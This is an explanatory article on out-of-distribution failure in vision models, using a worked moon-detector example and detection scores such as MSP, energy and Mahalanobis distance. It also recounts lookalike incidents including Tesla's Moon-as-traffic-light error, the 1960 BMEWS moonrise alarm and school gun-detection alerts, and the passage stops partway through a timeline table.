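# Out-of-distribution failure in vision models: when an unfamiliar object looks like a familiar one

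## How an image classifier decides, and what counts as unfamiliar

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one name from a fixed list. Its makers set the list when they train the program on many pictures, each labeled with the right name. In use, the classifier will also receive pictures of things that are not on the list. It gives these a name from the list too, sometimes with a probability of 99%, and the mistake is especially hard to catch when the unfamiliar object looks like something on the list. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution failure, where "distribution" is the statistical term for the whole population of images from which the training pictures came.

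### From pixels to a label

Suppose a classifier with three classes, apple, orange and banana, is given a photograph of an apple as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to larger patterns. The series ends with a much shorter list of numbers, called features, each of which rises when some visual pattern is present. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 features. Nobody picks the patterns by hand, and many have no ready name, but in this example one feature might track roundness, another redness, and another a long curved outline.

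A last layer turns the features into one raw score per class, the logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the apple logit might gain from roundness and redness and lose from a long curved outline. Say the logits come out at 4 for apple, 2 for orange and 0 for banana. A formula called softmax then converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total:

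- apple: e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = 54.6 / 63.0 = 86.7%
- orange: e² / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = 7.4 / 63.0 = 11.7%
- banana: e⁰ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = 1 / 63.0 = 1.6%

The class with the largest probability becomes the label.

Suppose the same classifier is given a red billiard ball that matches all three fruits badly, with logits of −2, −4 and −6, each six points lower than for the apple. Softmax again returns 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, because its output depends only on the differences between logits. A poor match to everything can therefore produce exactly the same output as a good match to apple. Even the least confident possible output, a third for each fruit, means only that the three classes fit equally well, and a bowl holding all three fruits might produce it too. The probabilities must add up to 100% over the trained classes, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these".

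*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) identified this closed set of answers as a large part of the problem. In its examples, a network labelled a photograph of rocks as a baseball and a fish of an unlisted kind as a hammerhead shark. According to the paper, rejecting images whose probabilities fall below a cut-off removes only a small fraction of unknown inputs, because the classifier is not uncertain about the rest.

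The exponential in the formula adds to the problem by making the probabilities sensitive to changes in the logits. Raising the apple logit from 4 to 6 increases the apple's probability from 86.7% to 98.0%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, identify this sensitivity as a source of unwarranted confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave the top digit an average probability of 91%.

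### What training rewards

A network begins with random weights. For each training picture, the training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If the picture shows an apple and the network gives "apple" a probability of 86.7%, the penalty is 0.14. At 98.0%, it is only 0.02. The procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

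The penalty falls only when the correct logit rises relative to the others. Any feature that tends to differ between apples and bananas can lower it, even if a person wouldn't use that feature to define an apple. A feature with the same value on every training picture can't help, because it shifts each logit by a fixed amount, which a constant could do just as well. Features that all fruit share and billiard balls lack don't help tell one fruit from another, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

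*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an aeroplane. The aeroplane looks like neither animal, but if it shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions a network loses all the information that training does not reward it for keeping. They assume that training compresses each image to exactly what is needed to predict its class. If every training image comes from one kind of source, such as X-rays, the network then discards whatever marks an image as an X-ray. They illustrate this informally with Barney, a purple cartoon character that a model might classify as a dinosaur while ignoring the purple. Real training compresses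 less thoroughly than the proof assumes. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained networks on artificial images whose shape, texture and colour they could vary independently. Properties irrelevant to the label became harder to read out of the network than before training, but they could still be read out at better than chance.

How much is lost seems to depend on the training pictures. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) examined eight narrow image collections, including tissue slides, satellite photographs, food and rocks. In six of the eight, the 2,048 features of a trained ResNet-50 varied in only about as many independent directions as there were classes, so the network had kept little beyond the information that separates the classes. The exceptions were rocks and household waste, where pictures within a single class already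 differ a great deal.

### Classifiers with a "no", and detectors

The fruit example is a multi-class classifier. A yes/no classifier ("boat" or "not boat") can have the same difficulty even though "no" is on its list, because it learns what counts as "no" from its training examples. If every training picture without a boat shows a street or a kitchen, a classifier that responds to water will score perfectly in training and then label an empty lake "boat".

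A catch-all class added to a multi-class model has the same limit. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class, and tested it on other objects. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which are much like cups, but did not reliably catch hamsters or mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. A catch-all class may be adequate for a fixed and predictable set of distractions, but most deployed systems do not face such a set.

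A one-class model is trained without negative examples. It learns what a single class looks like and rejects anything too different. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a "not-hotdog" detector, which treats hot dogs as normal and steaks, rice, cats and dogs as anomalies. But the model judges difference by its own features, so it will accept any object that produces hot-dog-like features.

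Unlike a classifier, an object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Many detectors can also mark a region as background, meaning that it contains no listed object. They learn what background looks like from the unlabeled parts of the training images. A detector may therefore give an unfamiliar object the wrong name, or treat it as background, as it would road or sky.

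### Kinds of unfamiliarity

An image is in-distribution (ID) when it comes from the same source and the same classes as the training images, like another apple photograph from the collection used for training. It is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or shows a class that was not in training.

An image can be unfamiliar in two ways, which call for different responses. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes and illustrates both with driving examples. Semantic shift occurs when an image shows something the model was never taught, such as a bicycle when the system has no bicycle class, so no label on its list is correct. Under covariate shift, the images look different but the correct labels stay the same, as when the system drives at night among familiar cars. For this system, a bicycle at night combines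 both shifts.

Papers differ on whether covariate shift counts as OOD, and benchmark papers often exclude it. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a car is OOD for an animal classifier, but a blurry dog is not, and the classifier should still label it a dog. In high-risk work such as medical imaging, however, developers may prefer a model that declines to classify any image unlike its training data, whatever the image shows.

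Images with semantic shift are called near-OOD if they resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they plainly do not. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, Zhang and colleagues count pictures of bottles and apples as near, because they also show single objects, and handwritten digits, textures and scenery as far. The labels depend on the training set and on who assigns them. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts the same collection of clothing pictures as near when the training images are handwritten digits, because the backgrounds have a similar style, and as far when they are colour photographs of objects. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted test sets by how difficult they were for detectors instead of by meaning. They classed iNaturalist, a set of nature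 photographs, as far, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near. A claim that a method handles near-OOD images well therefore means little unless we know which images were tested.

Open-set recognition is the task of naming the known classes correctly while rejecting everything else. For example, a food classifier should label a pizza as pizza and reject a selfie. Bendale and Boult approached this task by replacing softmax with OpenMax, a layer that can output "unknown". OpenMax compares an image's scores on all classes with the average scores of the class it most resembles, and treats a large distance as evidence of an unknown. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it may miss lookalikes, which are unfamiliar objects that share visible features with a trained class. A kind of shark the classifier was not trained on, for instance, may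 produce scores too close to those of a trained kind for OpenMax to reject it.

### Scoring the detectors

Most rejection methods compute an OOD score for each image and compare it with a threshold. The score can be the probability of the top class, with high values indicating a familiar image. Here are ten invented scores of this kind.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five familiar | 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.62 |
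| Five unfamiliar | 0.96, 0.75, 0.58, 0.51, 0.40 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a random unfamiliar one. Five familiar and five unfamiliar images make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar image at 0.96 scores below two familiar ones, the one at 0.75 scores below four, and the other three score below all five. So 2 + 4 + 15 = 21 pairs are in the right order, and the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

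AUROC depends only on how scores are ranked, so it can be high even when the probabilities are absurd. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier labelled noise images with 91% confidence, but they still obtained an AUROC of 0.90 for those images because real digits usually scored even higher.

FPR95 instead sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measures the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, so lower is better. With only five familiar images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 0.62. The unfamiliar images at 0.96 and 0.75 pass, and FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. A single odd familiar image can change this figure a lot. If the one at 0.62 had scored 0.90, the threshold would be 0.88 and FPR95 would be 20%.

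Neither number describes any particular image. The unfamiliar image at 0.96 outscores three of the five familiar ones, so a threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject those three. Even with a respectable AUROC of 0.84, no sensible threshold would reject this lookalike.

Papers differ in how they define FPR95, which can make their figures misleading to compare. Zhang and colleagues reverse the earlier definition and measure the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. On the ten scores above, their definition gives 60% and the first gives 40%. AUROC is the same under both. *Domain Feature Collapse*, by Yang and colleagues, reports an FPR95 of 53% for models trained on medical images and tested on handwritten digits. Under either definition, a threshold that gets 95% of one group right gets more than half of the other wrong, although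 people can easily tell a medical image from a handwritten digit.

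## A moon detector shown a planet

The Moon shares its shape and its dark background with several planets, so a moon detector makes a convenient worked example. Suppose one has only three features. All the numbers in the example are invented. They show how an error can arise, not how often one does. The features run from 0 to 1:

- r: how clearly the picture shows a round, bright disc
- d: how dark the surroundings of the disc are
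- c: how much crater-like mottling the disc has

The makers trained the detector on photographs of the Moon in various phases, and on "not moon" photographs of streets, faces and gravel paths. The moon logit is 4r + 2d + c − 4, and the "not moon" logit is always 0. With these two classes, softmax gives a probability of "moon" equal to e^z / (e^z + 1), where z is the moon logit. A telescope picture of Mars, with r = 1, d = 1 and c = 0.5, has a moon logit of 4 + 2 + 0.5 − 4 = 2.5, so its probability of "moon" is 12.18 / 13.18, or 0.92.

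| Picture | r | d | c | Moon logit | Probability of "moon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Moon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Crescent Moon | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Mars | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Saturn | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Mercury | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |

The detector labels all three planets "moon". The correct answer is "not moon", but the training pictures included no planets.

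Giving Mercury the same three values as the full Moon exaggerates their similarity only slightly. NASA's *That's No Moon…* describes a heavily cratered surface that people often compare with the Moon's. There is also some evidence that a network would respond similarly to the two surfaces. The network in *Lunar Crater Identification via Deep Learning* (2018) learned to find craters on elevation maps of the Moon, then found them on Mercury without retraining. The researchers checked the Mercury results only by eye, on one patch of the planet, and an elevation map is not a photograph, but a crater feature learned on the Moon does seem to carry over.

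A user who wants fewer false alarms might accept "moon" only above some probability. Any threshold low enough to keep the crescent (0.73 or below) also accepts Saturn and Mars, because both score higher than the crescent. A threshold of 0.93 rejects those two planets, but it also rejects the crescent and still accepts Mercury.

The feature c does separate the crescent from the planets, with a value of 1 for the crescent, 0.5 for Mars and 0 for Saturn, but the detector gives it too little weight. Compared with Mars, the crescent loses two points for its missing half-disc and gains only half a point for its extra mottling. If the weight on r stays at 4, the weight on c would have to exceed 1.2 for the crescent to outscore Saturn, and 4 for it to outscore Mars. So large a weight was not needed in training, because gravel is mottled too, which made a bright disc the more reliable clue, and no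 training picture showed a smooth disc that was not the Moon. Lookalike errors can therefore happen when a network has learned a distinguishing feature but gives it too little weight.

The detector also doesn't lower a planet's score for having unfamiliar features. A person would notice Saturn's rings, but the detector has no feature for rings, so Saturn loses points only for a less perfect disc and a lack of mottling. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that novelty detection from logits generally responds to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. They trained one network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while images from the other four classes strongly activated about six.

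The same hypothesis also explains the crescent's low score. A familiar object with a part missing lacks some familiar features, as a new object does. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in familiar pictures, the AUROC for telling familiar objects from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

### Four scores for familiarity

A better OOD score might flag the crescent planet as unfamiliar. Four scores are widely used, and three of them are computed from the logits. In the formulas below, zₖ is the logit of class k, and Σⱼ is a sum over all classes.

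Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class:

MSP = maxₖ e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP in 2016 as a baseline for later methods, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". "Moon" is the top class for all five pictures above, so each picture's MSP is the probability already in the table.

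The maximum logit leaves out the softmax step:

maximum logit = maxₖ zₖ

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced the maximum logit score for classifiers with many similar classes. Suppose the moon detector had separate classes for "full moon" and "nearly full moon", and a picture of the full Moon gave each a logit of 3. Softmax would split the probability between them, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would drop from 0.95 to 0.49 even though the picture is familiar. The maximum logit would still be 3. In the paper's tests, switching from MSP to the maximum logit made almost no difference for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, but raised the average AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama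 and colleagues, 2025) still calls the maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, and extends it by adding in some of the other high logits.

The energy score combines the logits of all the classes:

energy score = log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

This score comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), which draws on energy-based models. These models map each input to a single number, the energy, that should be low for familiar inputs. The score is the energy with its sign reversed, so high means familiar. (The general formula also has a "temperature" that rescales the logits, set to 1 here.) When one class's logit is much higher than the others, the score is close to that logit. For the full Moon, the score is log(e³ + 1), or 3.05.

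A simple identity connects the three scores:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

For the crescent this gives 1 − 1.31 = −0.31, which is the logarithm of 0.73. Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction loses useful information, because both terms tend to be higher for familiar images. The apple and the billiard ball from the fruit classifier have the same MSP, but their maximum logits are 4 and −2, and their energy scores are 4.14 and −1.86. In a real example from the paper, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a photograph of a house number an MSP of 0.99 and a familiar picture 1.0. Their energy scores were much further apart, at 7.11 and 11.19.

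However, the maximum logit and the energy score both depend on the overall level of the logits. Training does not directly control that level, because softmax uses only the differences between logits. In Dietterich and Guyer's network, the last layer's weights were centred almost exactly on zero, which they attributed to small starting weights and to weight decay, a routine adjustment that shrinks weights during training. Individual classes can also have high logits on every familiar image. *TriScore* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images before computing the energy.

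None of these refinements helps the moon detector, because only the moon logit varies between pictures. All three scores rise with that logit as long as it is above zero, so they rank the five pictures in the same order, with the crescent last.

The Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and returns to the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average features of each training class. They also compute a covariance matrix, shared by all the classes, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features rise and fall together. The squared distance from an image to the nearest class average is

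D² = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

where f is the image's list of features, μₖ is the average for class k and S is the covariance matrix. If the features vary independently, this becomes a short calculation. For each feature, subtract the average, divide by the standard deviation and square the result, then add up the squares. A low total means a familiar image.

Suppose the training moons had average values of 0.8, 1 and 0.9 for r, d and c, with standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, all rounded. The example uses only the distance from the moon average, because streets, faces and gravel have no meaningful shared average. The crescent's r is 1.5 standard deviations below average, which adds 1.5² = 2.25. Its d adds 0 and its c adds 0.25, for a total of 2.5. The total is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 for Mars and 0 + 0 + 20.25 = 20.25 for Saturn.

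| Picture | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Moon | 0.95 | 3 | 3.05 | 1.25 |
| Crescent Moon | 0.73 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.5 |
| Mars | 0.92 | 2.5 | 2.58 | 5 |
| Saturn | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.46 | 20.25 |
| Mercury | 0.95 | 3 | 3.05 | 1.25 |

A threshold of 3 on the squared distance keeps both moons and rejects Mars and Saturn. It works because the distance does not use the classifier's small weight on c. The training moons varied little in c, so a low value adds a lot to the distance. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) supports this account for real networks. It concludes that the score does not depend on the classifier's confidence, and reports that a version without separate class averages works about as well as the original.

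But a feature's variability is a poor guide to its relevance. If overexposure had washed out the craters in many of the training moons, c might have averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Mars would then have a squared distance of 1.25, smaller than either moon's, and Saturn's would shrink to 3.06, barely more than the crescent's 2.81.

Irrelevant features cause the opposite error. Suppose a fourth feature measures tree branches in front of the disc, and its average and standard deviation are both 0.1. A full Moon behind a branch, with a value of 0.6, would have 25 added to its squared distance, putting it further out than Saturn. A real network has many such features. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than the maximum logit in all five of Dietterich and Guyer's comparisons. Lee and colleagues had reported large gains over MSP, but their unfamiliar images came from other collections,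 such as photographs of house numbers. Dietterich and Guyer's tests included new classes held out from the training collection, which are more likely to resemble the familiar ones.

### When training never needs the craters

The detector described so far has a crater feature, but it could easily have lacked one. Streets and faces contain few bright discs on a dark background, so r and d may be enough to sort the training pictures. In that case, training does not push the network to represent mottling.

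With c removed, the squared distances depend only on r and d. The crescent's is 2.25, and the full Moon, Mars and Mercury are at 1 each. Saturn's drops to 0 because it matches the moon average exactly, so by this measure no object could be a more typical moon.

Switching to another score can't help this time, because Mars and the full Moon both have r = 1 and d = 1. Any score that uses only these features must give them the same value. Saturn, at r = 0.8 and d = 1, would match a Moon a few days short of full. A new score might recover a feature that the network underweights, but not one that it never learned. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish "indistinguishable" features, which are the same for familiar and unfamiliar images, from "irrelevant" ones, which hide a real difference between them. They found indistinguishable features when they showed dogs to a network that had learned only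 cats, trucks and aeroplanes.

The mottling may still register in the network's early layers, even if the last layer doesn't use it. The full method of Lee and colleagues therefore computes distances at many layers and combines them. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. They rejected 55% of the house numbers using only the final features and 91% using all the layers. However, the method needs sample images to set each layer's weight, and weights that work well for house numbers may not suit planets.

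Another remedy is to train the network on tasks that require it to learn more features. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and another on the same ten plus eighty more. They then tested how well the maximum logit over the original ten separated those classes from ten new ones. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89. A moon detector might likewise learn to detect craters if its makers also trained it to distinguish golf balls from ping-pong balls, since both are round but only golf balls have dimples.

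### Planets among the training pictures

The makers could also add pictures of Mars and Saturn to the "not moon" set, as developers of road-scene detectors have done with their own lookalikes. Suppose they do this with the original three-feature detector.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the detector's error multiplied by the value of the feature. The detector gives Saturn a 0.77 probability of being a moon when it should give 0, so the error is 0.77. Training on Saturn therefore lowers the weight on r in proportion to 0.77 × 0.8 = 0.62 and the weight on d in proportion to 0.77, but doesn't change the weight on c, because Saturn's c is 0. Training on Mars lowers the weights on r and d in proportion to 0.92 and the weight on c by half as much. As training on the planets lowers all the logits, the moons begin to score too low, and training on them raises the weights again.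 Since both moons have a c of 1, the weight on c rises at least as fast as the others. Over many steps, the detector comes to rely more on mottling and less on the disc.

If the moon logit becomes 3r + d + 6c − 7, the full Moon's logit is still 3, a probability of 0.95, and the crescent's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.82. Saturn's logit drops to −3.6, a probability of 0.03, and Mars's is 0, a probability of 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 now accepts both moons and rejects both planets.

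This threshold has to apply to the probability of "moon", not to the MSP. Saturn's MSP is now 0.97 because the detector assigns that probability to its other class.

Mercury still scores 0.95. Its features are identical to the full Moon's, so the two get the same logit whatever the weights are, and the same Mahalanobis distance.

Adding Mercury to the "not moon" set would not help either. Training would then contain identical inputs with opposite labels. If a share q of the pictures with r = d = c = 1 are moons, and the detector gives them all a probability p of "moon", the average penalty on them is

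−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q. With equal numbers of full Moons and Mercuries, the best answer is 0.5 for both, and the detector can no longer recognize a full Moon. With 99 full Moons for every Mercury, the best answer is 0.99 for both. The detector would be 99% confident that Mercury is the Moon, which is the correct probability given only its features.

### When the picture cannot settle it

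A detector can confuse two objects because its features miss the difference or because the picture doesn't show it. *Dueling Desolations* (Dunford, 2013) compares photographs of the Moon and Mercury side by side. In a sharp view of the whole disc, the Moon's "seas", vast dark plains of old lava, distinguish it from Mercury, which has nothing so obvious. A detector that confuses the two in such a view is missing a feature, like the detector without c, and training it on enough sharp pictures of both might add one.

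Other differences are harder to photograph. NASA's *Discover Mercury* describes giant cliffs that the Moon lacks. According to *What Does Planet Mercury Look Like?*, they are up to three kilometres high and hundreds of kilometres long, on a planet 4,880 kilometres across. In a picture where the disc is 200 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 24 kilometres, so a cliff would appear as a thin line of shadow at best. NASA also lists Mercury's core size and global magnetic field, which no camera can record.

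Now suppose the picture is so blurred that light and dark patches remain but nobody can tell a lava plain from a field of craters. An astronomer with only this picture could not tell Mercury from the Moon, and neither could a larger network or a better OOD score, because the image does not contain the information needed to distinguish them. More training on images of the same quality cannot help.

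A practical way to tell the three causes apart is to ask what could separate the two objects. If a different calculation on the network's existing features could separate them, the network has underweighted a feature. If no such calculation could, but a careful person could using the same picture, the network never learned the feature. If the person couldn't either, the answer has to come from outside the image.

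In a photograph taken from Earth, the disc's position in the sky would usually be enough to tell Mercury from the Moon. Mercury is the planet nearest the Sun (BCcampus, *Chapter 9 Cratered Worlds*), and from Earth it never appears more than about 28 degrees from the Sun. A full Moon is on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. If the camera records its location, its direction and the time, an almanac can show whether the Moon was in the frame.

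Apparent size distinguishes Mercury from the Moon just as decisively. Mercury is larger than the Moon but never comes closer to Earth than about 77 million kilometres, against the Moon's average of 384,000, so it looks at least 140 times smaller. With a camera that covers ten degrees of sky in 1,000 pixels, the Moon would be about 52 pixels wide and Mercury less than half a pixel. Image classifiers often don't receive this information, because pictures are usually cropped and scaled to a standard size first. A telescope's view of Mercury and an ordinary photograph of the Moon can then both fill the frame. To preserve the difference, the system would have to pass on the camera's field of view as a separate number.

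The date of a photograph alone can rule out the Moon in only some cases. The Moon's phases repeat about every 29.5 days, so a full disc photographed at new Moon must be something else, but one photographed at full Moon could be the Moon or another object.

The detector could use such evidence as another feature. Let p be 1 if the disc lies where an almanac places the Moon and 0 otherwise, and let the moon logit be 3r + d + 6c + 6p − 13. A full Moon in its proper place still gets a logit of 3, or a probability of 0.95. Mercury, anywhere else in the sky, gets a logit of −3, or a probability of 0.05. If a blurred picture has no record of where, when or how it was taken, p is unknown, and the detector can only rely on how often such pictures show the Moon.

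## The Moon taken for a traffic light, a crisp packet taken for a gun

In July 2021 a Tesla seems to have mistaken the Moon for a traffic light. Its owner, Jordan Nelson, was driving on a highway in North Carolina when, he said, the car kept trying to slow down. NDTV's *Tesla Autopilot Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* (2021) quotes his explanation that the Moon was "tricking the autopilot system" into seeing a flashing yellow signal.

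### What the video shows

Nelson filmed the view through the windscreen and the car's display together. Udayavani's *Tesla's Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021) describes a yellow traffic light appearing on the display while a yellow Moon is in the sky. The traffic light seems to come closer and pass, and then another appears.

The evidence that the car slowed is Nelson's own account. SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* notes that the speed on the display does not appear to change. When someone asked about this, Nelson replied that the car had not slowed sharply but that he had noticed the slowing.

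The claim that the Moon caused the lights on the display is also an inference, though a strong one. Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) reports that a second owner replied with a similar video, and a low yellow Moon resembles an amber lamp, since both are bright yellow discs against a dark background. But the video doesn't show the network's scores, and it can't show whether the training images included the Moon.

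The procession of lights in the video may have appeared because the software misjudged the Moon's distance. To draw a traffic light on the display, the software has to give it a position on the road ahead. If it placed the Moon a few dozen metres away, the car would soon drive past that position while the Moon stayed in view, and the software would have to place another light further on. Other designs might produce the same sequence.

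Tesla seems never to have commented publicly on the Moon error, so whether the company fixed it is unknown. An earlier, similar error occurred in 2020, when an owner's car mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign. According to Business Insider, a software update then solved the problem. In a later demonstration, a Tesla carrying Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, tried to drive through a red light when the signal for the left-turn lane went green. Vice reported that Musk's remedy was to train the network on more video of traffic lights, which for the Moon error would mean training it on more video of the Moon.

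### Motion, distance and a map

The car's own movement could have exposed the error, perhaps without more training. A traffic light's lamp 30 centimetres across looks as wide as the Moon, about half a degree, from 33 metres away. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in a second, so one second later the lamp would be 5 metres away and look about six times as wide, while the Moon would look no wider than before. A real lamp would also move towards the top of the windscreen as the car approached, while on a straight road the Moon would stay in the same place.

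Glare can make a distant lamp look larger than it is, which would make the first estimate of its distance wrong. But even a lamp 150 metres away would look almost a quarter wider after that second, while the Moon would stay the same size. A system that compared frames over time could therefore reject the Moon even if it couldn't tell the Moon from a lamp in a single frame.

A map could also have helped, since many highways have no traffic lights. But maps often omit temporary lights at roadworks, and a car that relied entirely on its map would drive straight through them.

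Different errors need different checks. Business Insider also describes a Tesla that responded to a truck carrying traffic lights. The lights were real, so a closer look wouldn't have helped, but their motion might have revealed the mistake, because lights on a moving truck don't approach a following car as fixed ones do. Another Tesla repeatedly stopped at the same place because of a stop sign pictured on a billboard. The picture looks larger as the car approaches, as a real sign does, so motion wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a map of stop signs might.

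### The Moon over Thule

Like learned models, systems that follow rules written by engineers can mistake the Moon for something else. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, part of the hand-programmed Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), reported the rising Moon as a missile attack.

The radar sent out two fans of beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history. A computer estimated an object's path from its position and speed. The Moon crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. This set off the highest alarm level then in use at NORAD, the command responsible for North American air defence.

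In 1957, the Air Force had required a system that rejected false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray does not list the Moon among these causes of false alarms. McManus (1996), a former technician at the site, says in the memoir *BMEWS* that the designers had apparently not considered that the beams would reach the Moon and return.

The radar could not properly measure the Moon's distance, which should have distinguished it from a missile. A radar calculates distance from how long an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of this radar's range, about 4,600 kilometres away, took 0.03 seconds. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* gives 2.6 seconds for an echo from the Moon. By then the radar had sent out many more pulses, so it could match the late echo to a recent pulse and place the object much too close. On the screens, according to Time, the Moon's echoes looked exactly like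 those of nearer missiles.

NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the system had not predicted any points of impact. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues give the same reason in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, quoted in the essay *The Moonrise Problem*, noted that an attack on the United States was also unlikely because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

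Wright (2015) says in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the warning came with 99.9% certainty, and that some sources describe a routine check while others describe panic. The more dramatic accounts deserve some caution. McManus recalls that NORAD locked the doors of its Cheyenne Mountain headquarters for hours, but according to Ray, its operations centre was at Ent Air Force Base at the time.

The repair, as McManus describes it, was a device called the "Moon Gater" that changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half. When an echo from the Moon arrived 2.6 seconds after its pulse, the receiver had moved to a different frequency and did not pick it up. Operators switched the device on whenever they expected a moonrise in the radar's view.

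Once the engineers understood the cause, they could write the missing rule. The developers of a neural network have no list of rules to amend, so they usually add training examples and test whether the error is gone. *The Moonrise Problem* argues that artificial examples have the same weakness as written rules, because people who forget the Moon when they write the rules will also forget it when they make up the examples. Recordings of the real world can include things nobody thought of, but only if those things happened while someone was recording.

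Fixing one lookalike also did not prevent mistakes over others. Satellites and their fragments soon set off more false alarms at BMEWS, and Ray records that engineers had to install a separate modification for them in July 1961.

### A linesman's head

Motion is less useful for telling a lookalike from the real object when the two move alike. In autumn 2020, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match between Inverness Caledonian Thistle and Ayr United kept turning to a linesman's bald head. The Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head* says the camera was programmed to follow the light-coloured ball and the sun was shining off the linesman's head. According to STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match*, the error was intermittent, and viewers of the live stream missed some of the action. Pixellot,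 the camera's maker, confirmed the problem and said it was working on an improvement.

A linesman's head is about the same size as the ball and often moves in the same direction, because he runs up and down the touchline to keep level with play. Position over time would be a better check, because a football may pass above the touchline but doesn't stay there at head height for several minutes.

### Two school alerts

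In the two school cases, software scans security camera footage for guns. Both companies have people check what the software flags, but police still came to both schools.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. One of them, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen, was holding a packet of Doritos, which software from the company Omnilert flagged as a possible gun. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* summarizes a lawsuit that the four students filed in November 2026. According to their complaint, the alert had a confidence of 90%, and Omnilert's monitoring staff approved the image before forwarding it.

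| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert reaches school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Three safety officials review the image and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer |
| 7:21 p.m. | Dispatchers send police |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

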